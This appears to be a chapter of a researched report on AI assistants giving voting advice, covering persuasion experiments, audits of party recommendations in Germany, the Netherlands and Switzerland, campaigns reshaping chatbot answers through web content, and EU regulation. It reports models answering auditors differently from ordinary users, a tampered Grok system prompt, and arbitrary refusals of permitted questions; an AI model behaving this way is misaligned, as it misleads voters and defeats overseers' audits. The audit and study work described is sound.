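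Tadepalli found no traces of AI persuasion in the 2026 midterm elections, where it might have left some if AI were as persuasive in practice as in experiments. One possible reason is that campaigns held back or could not use the leading models. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says that the company continued to ban political advertisements in ChatGPT and to prohibit anyone from using its products to mass-produce messages for or against a candidate. Campaigns could use them for internal briefings, translation and everyday writing.

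OpenAI's rules for campaigns do not cover models that anyone can download, and they do not prevent a provider from tilting its own answers. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Without knowing how many of these conversations took place, nobody can tell whether the lack of visible effects means that AI persuasion failed or that campaigns seldom tried it.

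Comparing election results with polls does not settle whether AI assistants influenced voters. A gap could reveal a late change of mind, but if assistants had been shifting opinions for months, the polls would have shifted too. An election result on its own also has no control group, so nobody knows how the same people would have voted without AI.

Researchers could instead compare districts where many people use assistants with districts where few do, but the effect would be hard to detect. Suppose a tilt in assistants' answers moves 1% of users from Party A to Party B, and that 60% of voters use assistants in half of the districts and 40% in the other half. The tilt then changes the gap between the parties by 1.2 percentage points in the first group and 0.8 in the second, a difference of 0.4. If other causes typically move a district's result 4 points from its expected value, detecting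 that difference reliably would take about 1,600 districts in each group, and the House of Representatives has only 435 seats. Districts with heavy AI use probably also have younger and better-educated voters, who may have changed their votes for reasons unrelated to AI.

The results can still count against the most dramatic predictions. If assistants had moved half of all voters by 21 points, as an overt conversation did, and all in the same direction, the country would have swung by about ten points, which would have been hard to miss.

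### Reach multiplied by effect

The number of votes a tilt moves depends on how many people it reaches and how strongly it affects them. The illustration below uses real figures where they exist and invented ones elsewhere, so its results are not estimates of what has happened or will happen.

Surveys by Epoch AI in spring 2026 suggest that about 4.3% of American adults, or roughly 11 million people, used Claude in a given week. The numbers in the second column come from applying the shares of conversations reported by Anthropic to this group, assuming that all of them vote, that each has ten conversations a week for eight weeks, and that every question about the election comes from a different person.

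| What the provider does | People reached | Effect | Votes moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips arguments into ordinary conversations | 11 million | 1 point (from the field experiment) | 110,000 |
| Tilts its answers to questions about the election | 4.5 million | 2 points (invented) | 90,000 |
| Tilts its recommendations to people who ask how to vote | 88,000 | 20 points (invented) | 17,600 |

The strongest effect moves the fewest votes because so few people ask for a recommendation. The weakest effect reaches everyone and so moves the most votes, but its true size could be zero and would probably be smaller for a well-known candidate than for basic income. The estimate in the second row depends entirely on an effect that nobody has measured in ordinary use. It would be about 22,000 votes if that effect were half a point and about 225,000 if it were 5 points.

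Free Systems expected 40% to 45% of American adults, or around 110 million people, to vote in the midterms. Moving 110,000 of them from one party to the other would change the national gap by 0.2 percentage points. The number moved would be perhaps ten times larger if every assistant leaned the same way, since about half of American adults use chatbots, according to surveys that Free Systems mentions.

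AI recommendations can also have a larger influence on particular contests than national totals suggest. Requests for advice may be concentrated in local elections and primaries, where voters know least. Suppose that 2% of the voters in a race with 100,000 voters ask an assistant whom to choose, and its tilt switches a fifth of them from one candidate to the other. Those 400 votes would change the gap between the two candidates by 0.8 points. Providers probably have little interest in who becomes a county judge, but their assistants could still favor a candidate by accident.

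### Tilting the answer to a question

The eight-week experiment tested arguments on a subject that users rarely raised, so the chatbot had to wait for an opening and then say little enough to avoid suspicion. The main gap in this evidence is that the experiment did not test slanted answers to people who asked for a recommendation and so raised the subject themselves.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes such a case. A liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt asked Claude for help with strategic voting in the mayoral primary. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a city council member. There is no sign that anyone had tilted this advice. But a provider that wanted to favour Bass would only have had to influence the voter's choice between two candidates when she was already torn. It would not have needed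 to change her politics or steer the conversation towards the election.

The overt experiments do not measure this kind of influence either. In them, an AI argued at length with people who had not asked for its advice, often against an opinion they already held. The e-book experiment did test recommendations to people who wanted them, but most of those people cared little which book they got.

Testing tilted voting advice directly would be difficult. To detect a change of 5 percentage points in how people vote, researchers would need about 3,200 people who asked for a recommendation, half of whom got a tilted answer and half a neutral one. If 0.8% of users ask during a campaign, as in the illustration, researchers would need a service with 400,000 users, more than a hundred times as many people as Kalla and his co-authors recruited. They could pay people to ask, but many of those people would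 not otherwise have wanted the advice and might follow it less readily than voters who did. An experiment during a real campaign could also change real votes. Using a past or foreign election would be safer, but participants would have less at stake.

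## What assistants tell voters, and who can change it

Testing how voters respond to tilted advice is hard, but researchers can find out what an assistant advises by asking it. Atkinson and Saproza gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the policy views of 6,022 people who voted in Germany's 2025 federal election and asked it which party each person should support.

### Gemini's advice to German voters

A post-election survey had asked these people to rate their positions on taxes, immigration and climate from 1 to 11, and how much each issue mattered to them from 1 to 5. Atkinson and Saproza scored the parties with the distance formula from the earlier worked example, using party positions assigned by political scientists. They compared Gemini's choice with the party each person had voted for and with the party that scored best under the formula, which they call the expert model.

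For just over half of the voters, Gemini chose a party that fitted them better than the one they had voted for. It chose the same party for just over a third and a worse fit for about 12%. On average, following its advice would have brought a voter about 1.5 points closer to her party on an issue of the highest importance.

The comparison with actual votes favors any adviser that uses the same three issues. Someone who chose the Social Democrats for their pension policy counts as badly matched if another party is closer to her on taxes, immigration and climate. The expert model could never do worse than the actual vote, because it picks the best-scoring party by definition. Agreement with that model is a harder test for Gemini, which chose the same party for just under 70% of voters.

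People who knew or cared less about politics stood to gain more. The predicted improvement was 43% larger for those with the least political interest than for those with the most, and 32% larger for those with the least education. Gemini's departures from the expert model harmed these groups no more than anyone else. This supports the hope that assistants could help voters whom voting advice applications rarely reach, at least if those voters ask for advice and can say what they want.

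### Why the AfD came up so often

Gemini advised 29% of the sample to vote for the far-right AfD. The expert model recommended it to 19% or 20%, and just under 15% reported voting for it. The left-wing party Die Linke received under 2% of Gemini's recommendations, compared with 5% of the expert model's.

When Gemini disagreed with the expert model, it usually recommended a party on the same side of politics. Its extra AfD recommendations went overwhelmingly to people the expert model matched with the conservative CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP, while most of the recommendations Die Linke lost went to the Social Democrats. Such errors can still matter a great deal, since the CDU/CSU had ruled out governing with the AfD.

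Atkinson and Saproza suggest several possible causes:

- **Attention.** Journalists and academics write a lot about the AfD, so its name probably appears more often in the training data than the names of smaller parties.
- **Party positions.** If Gemini considers the CDU/CSU more moderate on immigration than the experts do, it will send more opponents of immigration to the AfD.
- **A different rule.** Gemini may favour parties that take a strong stand on the voter's side over parties that stand close to her.

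Suppose a voter is at 8 on immigration, one party is also at 8, and another is at 11. The distance formula favors the first party. A directional rule multiplies the voter's distance from the midpoint of 6 by the party's. The first party scores 2 × 2 = 4 and the second 2 × 5 = 10, so the more extreme party wins. But this rule should also have helped Die Linke against the more moderate Social Democrats, and Gemini helped the Social Democrats instead. Attention explains both errors better, although the study tested neither explanation.

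Some survey respondents may have hidden that they voted for the AfD. That would widen the gap between Gemini's advice and the reported votes, but it could not explain the gap between Gemini and the expert model.

The study covers one model and three issues. Atkinson and Saproza uploaded the voters' data in files of 20 people, whereas a real user asks for herself, rarely expresses her views as numbers, and often has earlier conversations that may affect the answer. It is also unclear whether Gemini saw how each person voted. The researchers say they gave it only preferences and priorities, but they list the party each person voted for among the columns of the data they prepared for uploading. If Gemini saw the votes, it may have copied some of them.

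### Two parties for most Dutch voters

A Dutch test found a more extreme pattern. Before the October 2025 parliamentary election, the Netherlands' data protection authority compared four chatbots with two established voting advice applications (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *AP warns*, 2025). *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reports that the authority gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament.

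The chatbots put one of two parties first in more than 56% of cases. *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (DutchNews.nl, 2025) reports that about 30% of the recommendations went to the far-right PVV and 25% to the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. With equal numbers of profiles for some 15 parties, perfect matching would have put one of these two first in about 13% of cases. One chatbot did so more than 80% of the time. The Christian democratic CDA and three smaller parties almost never came first, even when a profile matched their views exactly.

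Polls had forecast that the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA would win the most seats. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a language model may pick a prominent party on the voter's side because it seems a safe choice, and may fail to tell similar parties apart. This resembles the attention explanation for the AfD. But prominence cannot be the whole explanation, because the chatbots also recommended JA21 surprisingly often, even though this young right-wing party had less media coverage.

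The authority tested models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, the German and Dutch results both suggest that assistants can match voters to the left or right more reliably than to a particular party. Following the advice would then be riskier for voters in countries with many parties.

### Left on principles, cautious on referendums

Many audits of political slant ask a model for its own opinions and usually find that it leans left. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026), 66 models filled in smartvote's questionnaire, and all of them landed to the left of the average member of the Swiss parliament.

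Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 national referendums and asked them to vote yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost every time. The other eight had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with The Centre, a centrist party, on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums.

A tendency to reject change may explain part of the shift. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals and Mistral's model on 40, and each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Left-wing parties more often support change, so a model that tends to reject it will disagree with them without being conservative on the issues. The models may also have reproduced results from their training data, since GPT-5.4 voted with the majority of Swiss voters on 47 of the 48 proposals. But that would not explain the shift away from the left.

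The language of the question mattered too. Mistral's model answered yes to 17% of the proposals in German and to 82% of those it responded to in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages on 47 proposals.

A model's answers to political questionnaires are also a poor guide to its voting advice. Models lean left on questionnaires, yet Gemini recommended the AfD too often, and four chatbots favoured the PVV even more than GroenLinks-PvdA. An audit of voting advice therefore has to test the advice itself.

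### What would count as neutral?

Atkinson and Saproza's figures show why people can disagree about neutrality even when they agree on the facts. If neutrality means recommending parties in proportion to their votes, the AfD should get about 15% of recommendations. If it means applying the distance formula, the AfD should get 19% or 20%, so even the expert model recommends the AfD too often by the first standard. Adding pensions or foreign policy to the formula would probably change its figure.

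Providers define neutrality by how their assistants handle questions. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test of whether the model stays objective when given emotionally charged prompts as well as ordinary ones. Anthropic trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026). An assistant could achieve both of these reasonable aims and still recommend the AfD to too many conservative voters, because the aims concern how it discusses politics, not how it matches people with parties.

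The results of audits of factual answers also depend on the standard used. The company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to four major chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, so most of the failures must have involved bias or sources, which depend more on the auditors' judgement. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false foreign narratives about three-quarters of the time. An expert on online information told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with an ordinary search engine.

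Any definition will also have political opponents. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* notes that the companies are defending themselves against accusations from the right that their models are biased against conservatives. MIT researchers studying assistants' answers to voters told Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, that it was too early to draw definitive conclusions about systematic bias, but that voters should not treat AI as a neutral source.

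### How many voters ask

In a Pew survey of 5,273 American adults in October 2026, 8% said they were using chatbots to find information about the midterms (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). That would be about 20 million adults nationwide. Looking up candidates' positions and checking facts were among the most common purposes.

Figures from other surveys differ because the questions differ. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 15% of 1,892 registered voters polled in May thought they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. Caucus AI researches how campaigns can influence chatbots' answers, so it has a commercial interest in a high number. In the same poll, 62% planned to use Google Search, which often puts an AI summary above its results. Many people may therefore read an AI's account of a candidate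 without having chosen to consult an AI.

Far fewer people want AI to tell them how to vote. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found that 63% of American adults were not comfortable using a chatbot to help decide which candidate to vote for. *Don't ask AI for election advice* (de León, Votta and colleagues, 2025) found that one in ten people in the Netherlands was likely to ask an AI for voting advice. The share was 17% among people aged 18 to 34 and 6% among those aged 55 and over.

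In Caucus AI's poll, only 9% of people who were undecided about which party to support for Congress expected to use a chatbot, compared with 15% of Democratic and 17% of Republican voters. The undecided were also less likely to use each of the other sources. If people do as they expect, assistants will mostly reach those who have already chosen a party. That would limit how much a tilt in assistants' answers could affect a national contest, but it would also mean that the voters with the most to gain from advice may not ask for it.

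### Rules against recommending, and what happens in practice

During the 2024 US election, OpenAI worked to ensure that ChatGPT did not recommend candidates "even when asked". For 2026, OpenAI says it aims to keep ChatGPT's responses politically neutral. Anthropic wants Claude to help users reach their own conclusions. Anthropic reports that in its tests before the midterms, two Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the candidates and races. Searching should reduce errors from outdated training data.

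Users often get a recommendation anyway. Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tested usually named a party when pressed. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a libertarian in Atlanta who asked ChatGPT which candidate in Georgia's Republican primary was the most libertarian. It didn't name one at first, but when he told it to go by the candidates' records, it suggested Brad Raffensperger, who was running for governor. A Californian who faced 61 candidates for governor uploaded his ballot to Claude, narrowed the field to two Democrats with its help, and finished the ballot in under half an hour.

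Each man gave the system a standard and asked who met it, so neither had to trick it. An assistant can answer such a question without expressing a political preference. A rule against endorsements doesn't cover this kind of matching, but the matching can still be biased, as it was in the German study.

NPR followed Adam Johnson, a voter in West Virginia, as he spent hours discussing his ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot had previously refused to discuss politics with him. This time it said that it should not tell him how to vote, but offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose. On immigration, it could list the Republican senator's record in detail but had found less about her Democratic challenger, so it declined to guess the challenger's views. That was honest, but it left him with a fuller picture of the incumbent. Yamil Velez, one of the researchers behind the eight-week experiment,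 told The Philadelphia Inquirer that current tools probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media.

Refusals can also be arbitrary. In Barmettler's study, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the referendum questions when given only a short summary in German, but 13% when given the full official text. Grok refused more often when given longer texts. When refusals depend this much on wording, the people who go without advice are mainly those who do not think to rephrase the question.

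The Dutch authority wants providers to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice at all. Velez asks what voters would do instead, since few will spend hours researching a local race. One user in Baltimore said he had spent about 20 hours on his previous ballot and one hour on this one, using Claude and checking some of its links. If chatbots refused completely, they would give no bad recommendations, but people like him would have to go back to sources with their own slants, or to guessing.

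### A change from inside the company

The tilts found in the German and Dutch tests were probably accidental. The best-known example of a deliberate tilt came in May 2025, when Grok began replying to posts on the social network X about baseball and other unrelated subjects with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation, in breach of its policies. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts and tighten its review of changes.

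If xAI's account is right, one person who could edit a few lines of text introduced the tilt without the company's approval, and the change reached a huge number of users at once. People noticed within hours because the replies made no sense in context.

### Campaigns that write for chatbots

Outsiders can change an assistant's answers by changing the web pages it reads. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) reports that a chatbot, when asked whom to support in a Democratic primary for Missouri's state legislature, recommended Tanya Lakins over Dustin Lloyd, citing her focus on small businesses. Lloyd cared about small businesses too, but the chatbots had found little about him. After he added material about himself to his website, the chatbot recommended him.

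This is one anecdote, and chatbots can give different answers to the same question anyway. It also isn't clear that Lloyd did anything wrong. If the new material was accurate, voters got a more complete answer than before. But they should worry that it took so little to reverse the recommendation when neither candidate's policies had changed.

Lloyd was following advice from CampSight, a tool that a progressive group launched in June 2026 to show candidates how chatbots describe them. Its advice was to improve his pages on Wikipedia and the election site Ballotpedia, and to start discussions on Reddit. Jordan Haines, whose team built CampSight and who has an interest in promoting it, told Marketplace (*Candidates campaign for AI attention*, 2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over chatbots' answers. But Beth Simone Noveck, who studies AI and democracy at Northeastern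 University, told The New York Times that models change too unpredictably for anyone to control the process easily.

Richer campaigns could publish far more than a page of questions and answers. The consulting firm Dewey Square found that far-right sites and sites with very low factual standards had made their pages easier for AI tools to read than centre-left or highly factual outlets had. An assistant that treats every readable page alike would draw on a skewed sample of the web, even if nobody had written a page to deceive it.

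A provider can limit this by restricting the assistant's sources. Wahl.Chat, a chatbot built for Germany's 2025 election, relies on party manifestos and tells users when a manifesto does not address their question, its co-founder Michel Schimpf told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien. Parties write their own manifestos, but voters know that. The method works less well for a county judge who has no manifesto.

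### How far a designer could push the results

*Recommender Systems for Democracy* (Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues, 2025) examines how much a dishonest designer or candidate could gain by manipulating a voting advice application. It uses data from Switzerland's 2019 and 2023 elections collected by smartvote, an application that about a fifth of eligible Swiss voters use. The paper measures how often a party or candidate appeared among the top recommendations, and calculates the most each trick could raise that number.

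| Trick | Who could use it | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions that suit one party | Question writers | 261% |
| Giving milder answers | Candidates | 248% |
| Changing how the tool measures distance | Operator | 105% |
| Changing the values of the weights | Operator | About 15% |

These increases are relative, so a party that had filled 5% of the top places would fill about 18% after a rise of 261%. They are also best-case results for someone rigging the questions, who would need data on voters' answers to choose them so well. The earlier Belgian simulation moved parties' shares by several points even though it drew its statements at random, so deliberate selection could have a larger effect.

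Changing the weights mattered much less than the worked example with Parties A and B might suggest. Smartvote asks 75 questions, so changing the weight of a few seldom alters the result. Someone who gives an assistant three priorities is closer to the worked example, so the weights could matter more.

The distance measure that smartvote used in those elections squared the differences between answers, which rewarded mild answers. On most smartvote questions, "no" counts as 0, "rather no" as 25, "rather yes" as 75 and "yes" as 100. If a candidate who believes "yes" answers "rather yes", her squared difference from a voter who answered "yes" rises from 0 to 25², or 625. Her squared difference from a voter who answered "no" falls from 100² to 75², a drop of 4,375. If the tool added up plain differences instead, she would lose as much with the first voter as she gained with the second, 25 points.

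Berdoz and colleagues could find this weakness because the formula and data were available, and smartvote's operator contributed to their proposed fixes. Critics of AI assistants can see that Gemini recommended the AfD too often by the expert model's standard, but they can't tell which step in its processing would have to change.

### When several assistants lean the same way

Assistants' errors would partly cancel out if they leaned in different directions, but the evidence on whether they do is mixed. In Barmettler's questionnaire data, leading models from 19 families agreed with one another more than Swiss politicians of the same party do (92.3% versus 88.6%). Whether a model was Chinese or Western, or whether anyone could download it, made no detectable difference. The models differed much more on the referendums, where Grok voted yes on 6% of the proposals and Llama, in German, on 65%.

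Even a moderate correlation removes most of the protection that competition offers. In the earlier example, a 1% tilt among 2 million undecided voters changed the gap between two parties by 40,000 votes if they all used one assistant. If they are divided equally among n assistants whose leans have a correlation of r, the typical change is

40,000 × √[(1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n]

With ten assistants and no correlation, this gives the earlier figure of about 12,600 votes. With a correlation of 0.5 it gives about 29,700, and increasing the number of assistants to a hundred lowers that only to 28,400. Nobody has measured the correlation for voting advice. It can't be inferred from models' agreement on a questionnaire, because their opinions predict their recommendations poorly.

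Some assistants may lean towards the user's own politics instead of favouring one party. David Rand, who studies AI persuasion at Cornell, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI tends to mirror users' biases. An assistant that made Democrats and Republicans more partisan might hardly change vote totals. But it could leave both groups more confident without having learned anything, as the behavioural researcher Rafael Batista warned in his interview with NPR.

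Assistants can also come to share a political lean more directly, by using the same sources. When Caucus AI asked three chatbots about Mary Peltola, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Alaska, all three repeated her slogan, "Fish. Family. Freedom." In another test, according to The New York Times, new text on Wikipedia appeared in a chatbot's answer after about 12 minutes. A campaign that changes one widely read page may therefore change what several competing assistants tell voters, without any action by their providers.

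## Whether the influence can be detected, disclosed and regulated

People can contest a bias in an assistant's recommendations only if somebody finds it. A voter sees only the answers she receives. An outside auditor can collect thousands of answers, but only the provider has the conversation logs and every version of the assistant's instructions. Warnings help users resist an AI that tries to persuade them, and auditors can find fairly small biases if they know where to look, but few laws would require a provider to correct them.

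### Which warnings help users

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a language model instructed to change their minds. Participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in one experiment, and one of fifteen political issues with Grok 4.5 in the other. Some participants first read a short warning that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively.

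The warning reduced the change in people's opinions by about half (48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%). In absolute terms, the reduction was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because on many issues the models did not move people far even without the warning. Telling people which side the model would argue for had no detectable effect beyond that of the general warning. People's trust in AI did not detectably fall.

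A label saying only that the user is talking to an AI seems to have no effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested such a label on 1,500 British adults, who talked to a chatbot arguing for a policy on behalf of a campaign.

| What participants saw | Shift towards the policy (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A label identifying the AI | 13.1 points |
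| The label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

Nearly everyone in all three groups knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them no new information. This suggests that a similar notice required by the EU's AI Act may also add little. Since August 2026, the Act has required providers to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot.

General warnings about bias can also fail to reduce AI's persuasiveness. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT then tried to persuade them of the economists' view without making anything up. A note that AI systems may be biased despite their developers' efforts had no detectable effect. A note that ChatGPT leaned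 towards the party the participant opposed reduced persuasion by 23%, and a stronger version reduced it by 28%. Among participants who saw the stronger version, 22% completely reversed their view, compared with 34% of those who saw no note.

The two general warnings may have had different effects because Orchinik and Rand warned of deliberate manipulation, while DiGiuseppe and Robison's general note described a flaw that developers were trying to fix. People may be more careful when they think somebody wants something from them. They also need a reason to resist, which may be why warnings and "Sponsored" labels had so little effect on book buyers who would have been content with many of the titles.

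A warning weakens the influence of good advice as well as bad. Suppose 100 people would follow an assistant's recommendation, which is good for 90 of them and bad for 10. A warning that halves the assistant's influence would stop 5 people from following bad advice and 45 from following good advice. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the warnings left more people holding views that most economists consider wrong.

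That experiment also shows how easily people can discredit an assistant. The stronger note used only true facts about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans read that he had donated to Joe Biden's re-election campaign, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. The same chatbot could therefore look hostile to either party. A politician who disliked an assistant's accurate answers could discredit it in the same way.

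Disclosing an aim works only if the provider has one and admits it. Disclosure therefore suits campaign chatbots better than general assistants, whose bias may be secret or accidental. Users sometimes sense a hidden bias, as they did slightly in Kalla's eight-week experiment, but a vague suspicion is not enough to identify the favoured party.

### How an outside audit works

Auditors can look for a tilt by asking an assistant the same thing on behalf of opposing sides. This is called a paired-prompt audit, and it has five steps:

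1. Write a request that favours one side, such as a request for an essay defending the Democrats' health policy.
2. Make a copy that changes only the side, so that it asks for an essay defending the Republicans' health policy.
3. Send each request in a new conversation, and repeat the test with other topics and wordings.
4. Score all the answers by the same criteria, such as the depth of the analysis and the strength of the evidence.
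5. Compare the two sets of scores. If one side regularly gets better answers, the assistant has a tilt.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes such a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Two newer Claude models scored 95% and 96%, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026).

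A Claude model did the grading and might have favoured Claude. Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the same pairs, and the two graders agreed 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar test. But graders who agree could both be wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. Anthropic has published its questions and grading instructions, so outsiders can repeat the test with their own grader.

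Graders can also look for what an answer leaves out. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), a grading model rates each pair of answers from 0 to 2 for bias, partly by checking which information each answer includes, omits or puts first. It also records whether the bias leans left or right. Checking for omissions and emphasis comes closer to measuring the tilt the critics fear than counting refusals or caveats does.

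Auditors can test recommendations more strictly with invented candidates. They write two candidates' records, describe a voter, and ask the assistant to choose a candidate based only on the records. They label the first candidate a Democrat and the second a Republican in half the tests, and swap the labels in the other half. An assistant that ignored the labels would recommend the Democrat half the time, whichever record it preferred.

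### How small a tilt an audit can find

Chance also affects the results, so the number of answers limits how small a tilt an audit can detect. If an untilted assistant would recommend each party half the time, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n) ≈ 0.98 ÷ √n

where n is the number of independent answers.

| Answers collected | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 percentage points |
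| 400 | ±4.9 points |
| 1,350 | ±2.7 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point |

If an assistant recommends the Democrat in 53% of 100 answers, an auditor can say only that the true share is probably between 43% and 63%, which is consistent with no tilt. With the same percentage over 10,000 answers, the range would be 52% to 54%.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a tilt, an auditor needs about 800 answers if the tilt is 5 points and about 20,000 if it is 1 point. A 5-point tilt changes the recommendation for 5 in every 100 users. If one in five of them votes differently as a result, 1% of all users switch, the shift assumed in the earlier example of the undecided voters. Sending 800 questions to an assistant is cheap, so an auditor who picked the right contest could usually find a 5-point tilt.

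Picking the right contest to test is harder. Anthropic's 1,350 pairs include nine per topic. If each pair favoured one side or the other, the margin of error for a single topic would be about 33 points, so a strong tilt on one issue could go unnoticed in a good overall score. Testing all 435 races for the US House of Representatives with 800 answers each would take 348,000 answers per assistant. By the usual statistical standard, about 22 of those races would appear tilted by chance, and the auditors would have to test them again.

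Auditors cannot swap the records of real parties, so they need another standard for judging whether a chatbot matches voters to the right party. Before Hungary's 2026 election, the civil liberties group Liberties tested ChatGPT with sets of political beliefs from a Hungarian voting advice application. ChatGPT gave match percentages to many parties, including some that were not standing, but never to Tisza, the main challenger to the governing party. It directed voters with Tisza's views to a much smaller party instead, a problem that an audit of American topics could not have revealed.

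### What an audit can miss

A model may answer an auditor differently from an ordinary user. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six leading models the 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree most. Without any information about the asker, the models gave answers closer to the Democrats' on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the question began with a statement that the asker was a conservative Republican, that share fell to between 14% and 43%. For a progressive Democrat, it rose to between 85% and 93%.

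Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models to describe who was probably asking the unmarked questions. In 94% of replies, the models described a researcher, pollster or academic. Standard audits may therefore partly measure how models respond when they infer that an auditor is asking.

The experiment concerned the models' own opinions, but a good adviser should give different recommendations to a conservative and a progressive. The danger is that an assistant guesses a voter's politics from her job or home town and recommends a party on that basis, even though her stated priorities match a different party better. Auditors could test for this by keeping the voter's priorities fixed and changing only her background.

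Auditors usually start with an empty account, so they can't easily imitate the memory an assistant may have built up over months of talking to a voter. They could invent a conversation history, but it may be unrealistic. They could also ask volunteers to put test questions to their own assistants, though volunteers are probably more interested in politics than most people.

Audits also go out of date. Anthropic regularly updates Claude's system prompt and says the prompt can substantially change the answers, so a score for one version may not apply to the next. In Anthropic's comparison, GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt and may have answered differently from the products that voters use. Other companies that build services on Claude may configure it to reflect their own views, so the same model could pass an audit in one app and lean towards a party in another.

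Anthropic's test covers only the first reply to a short request. In the e-book experiment, Salvi and colleagues found that models adapted their sales tactics as the conversation went on. A similar political tilt might emerge only after several exchanges, or appear in the last few days of an election campaign and disappear before an auditor could publish any findings.

### Whether EU law forbids a truthful tilt

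The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* and DLA Piper (2025), the ban applies when an AI system meets three conditions:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
- The distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to do so.

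A provider that secretly ranked parties to suit itself might meet the first condition, because telling a user that a party is "best for you" would be deceptive. The European Commission's guidelines treat persuasion as lawful when it appeals to reason and emotion and explains the system's objectives, which a secret ranking would not do. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban can apply without any intention to manipulate. Still, it would be hard to call an accidental lean in the training data a manipulative technique.

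The second condition raises a problem of proof. If a tilt in the recommendations changes the vote of one user in a hundred, a regulator may be able to show that it changed the group's behaviour without being able to identify anyone whose vote it changed. This does not necessarily defeat the regulator's case, because the ban covers distorting the behaviour of a group.

Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the guidelines mention physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. A voter who supports a slightly less suitable party does not obviously suffer any of these. A lawyer could argue that swinging an election harms a whole country, because the guidelines also take scale into account. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and European Partnership for Democracy's *Prohibited Artificial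 Intelligence Practices under the AI Act* criticizes their lack of concrete examples about elections. The ban therefore probably does not cover most recommendations that are truthful but tilted.

### Voting advice as a high-risk use

The AI Act also has a category of high-risk systems, which companies may sell if they assess and reduce the risks and make sure the systems perform accurately. The category includes AI intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify AI-based voting advice applications as high-risk, even if they are designed to be fair. The classification depends on the system's purpose, so a regulator would not have to show that it had changed any votes.

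General-purpose assistants are a less clear case, because their providers do not build them to influence elections. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) explains that the draft exempts chatbots with sufficient safeguards, such as refusing to give voting advice or providing only neutral, factual information about elections. By implication, a chatbot that readily recommends parties could count as a voting advice application. The organisation wants the Commission to state this explicitly.

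These rules would give providers a strong reason to make their assistants refuse, because refusing costs less than testing the advice for accuracy and bias. Voters would then lose help that Atkinson and Saproza found could most benefit those least interested in politics. An assistant that named no party could also still favor one candidate by describing that candidate's record in detail and a rival's in a sentence, and it would be hard to show that this was not "neutral, factual" information.

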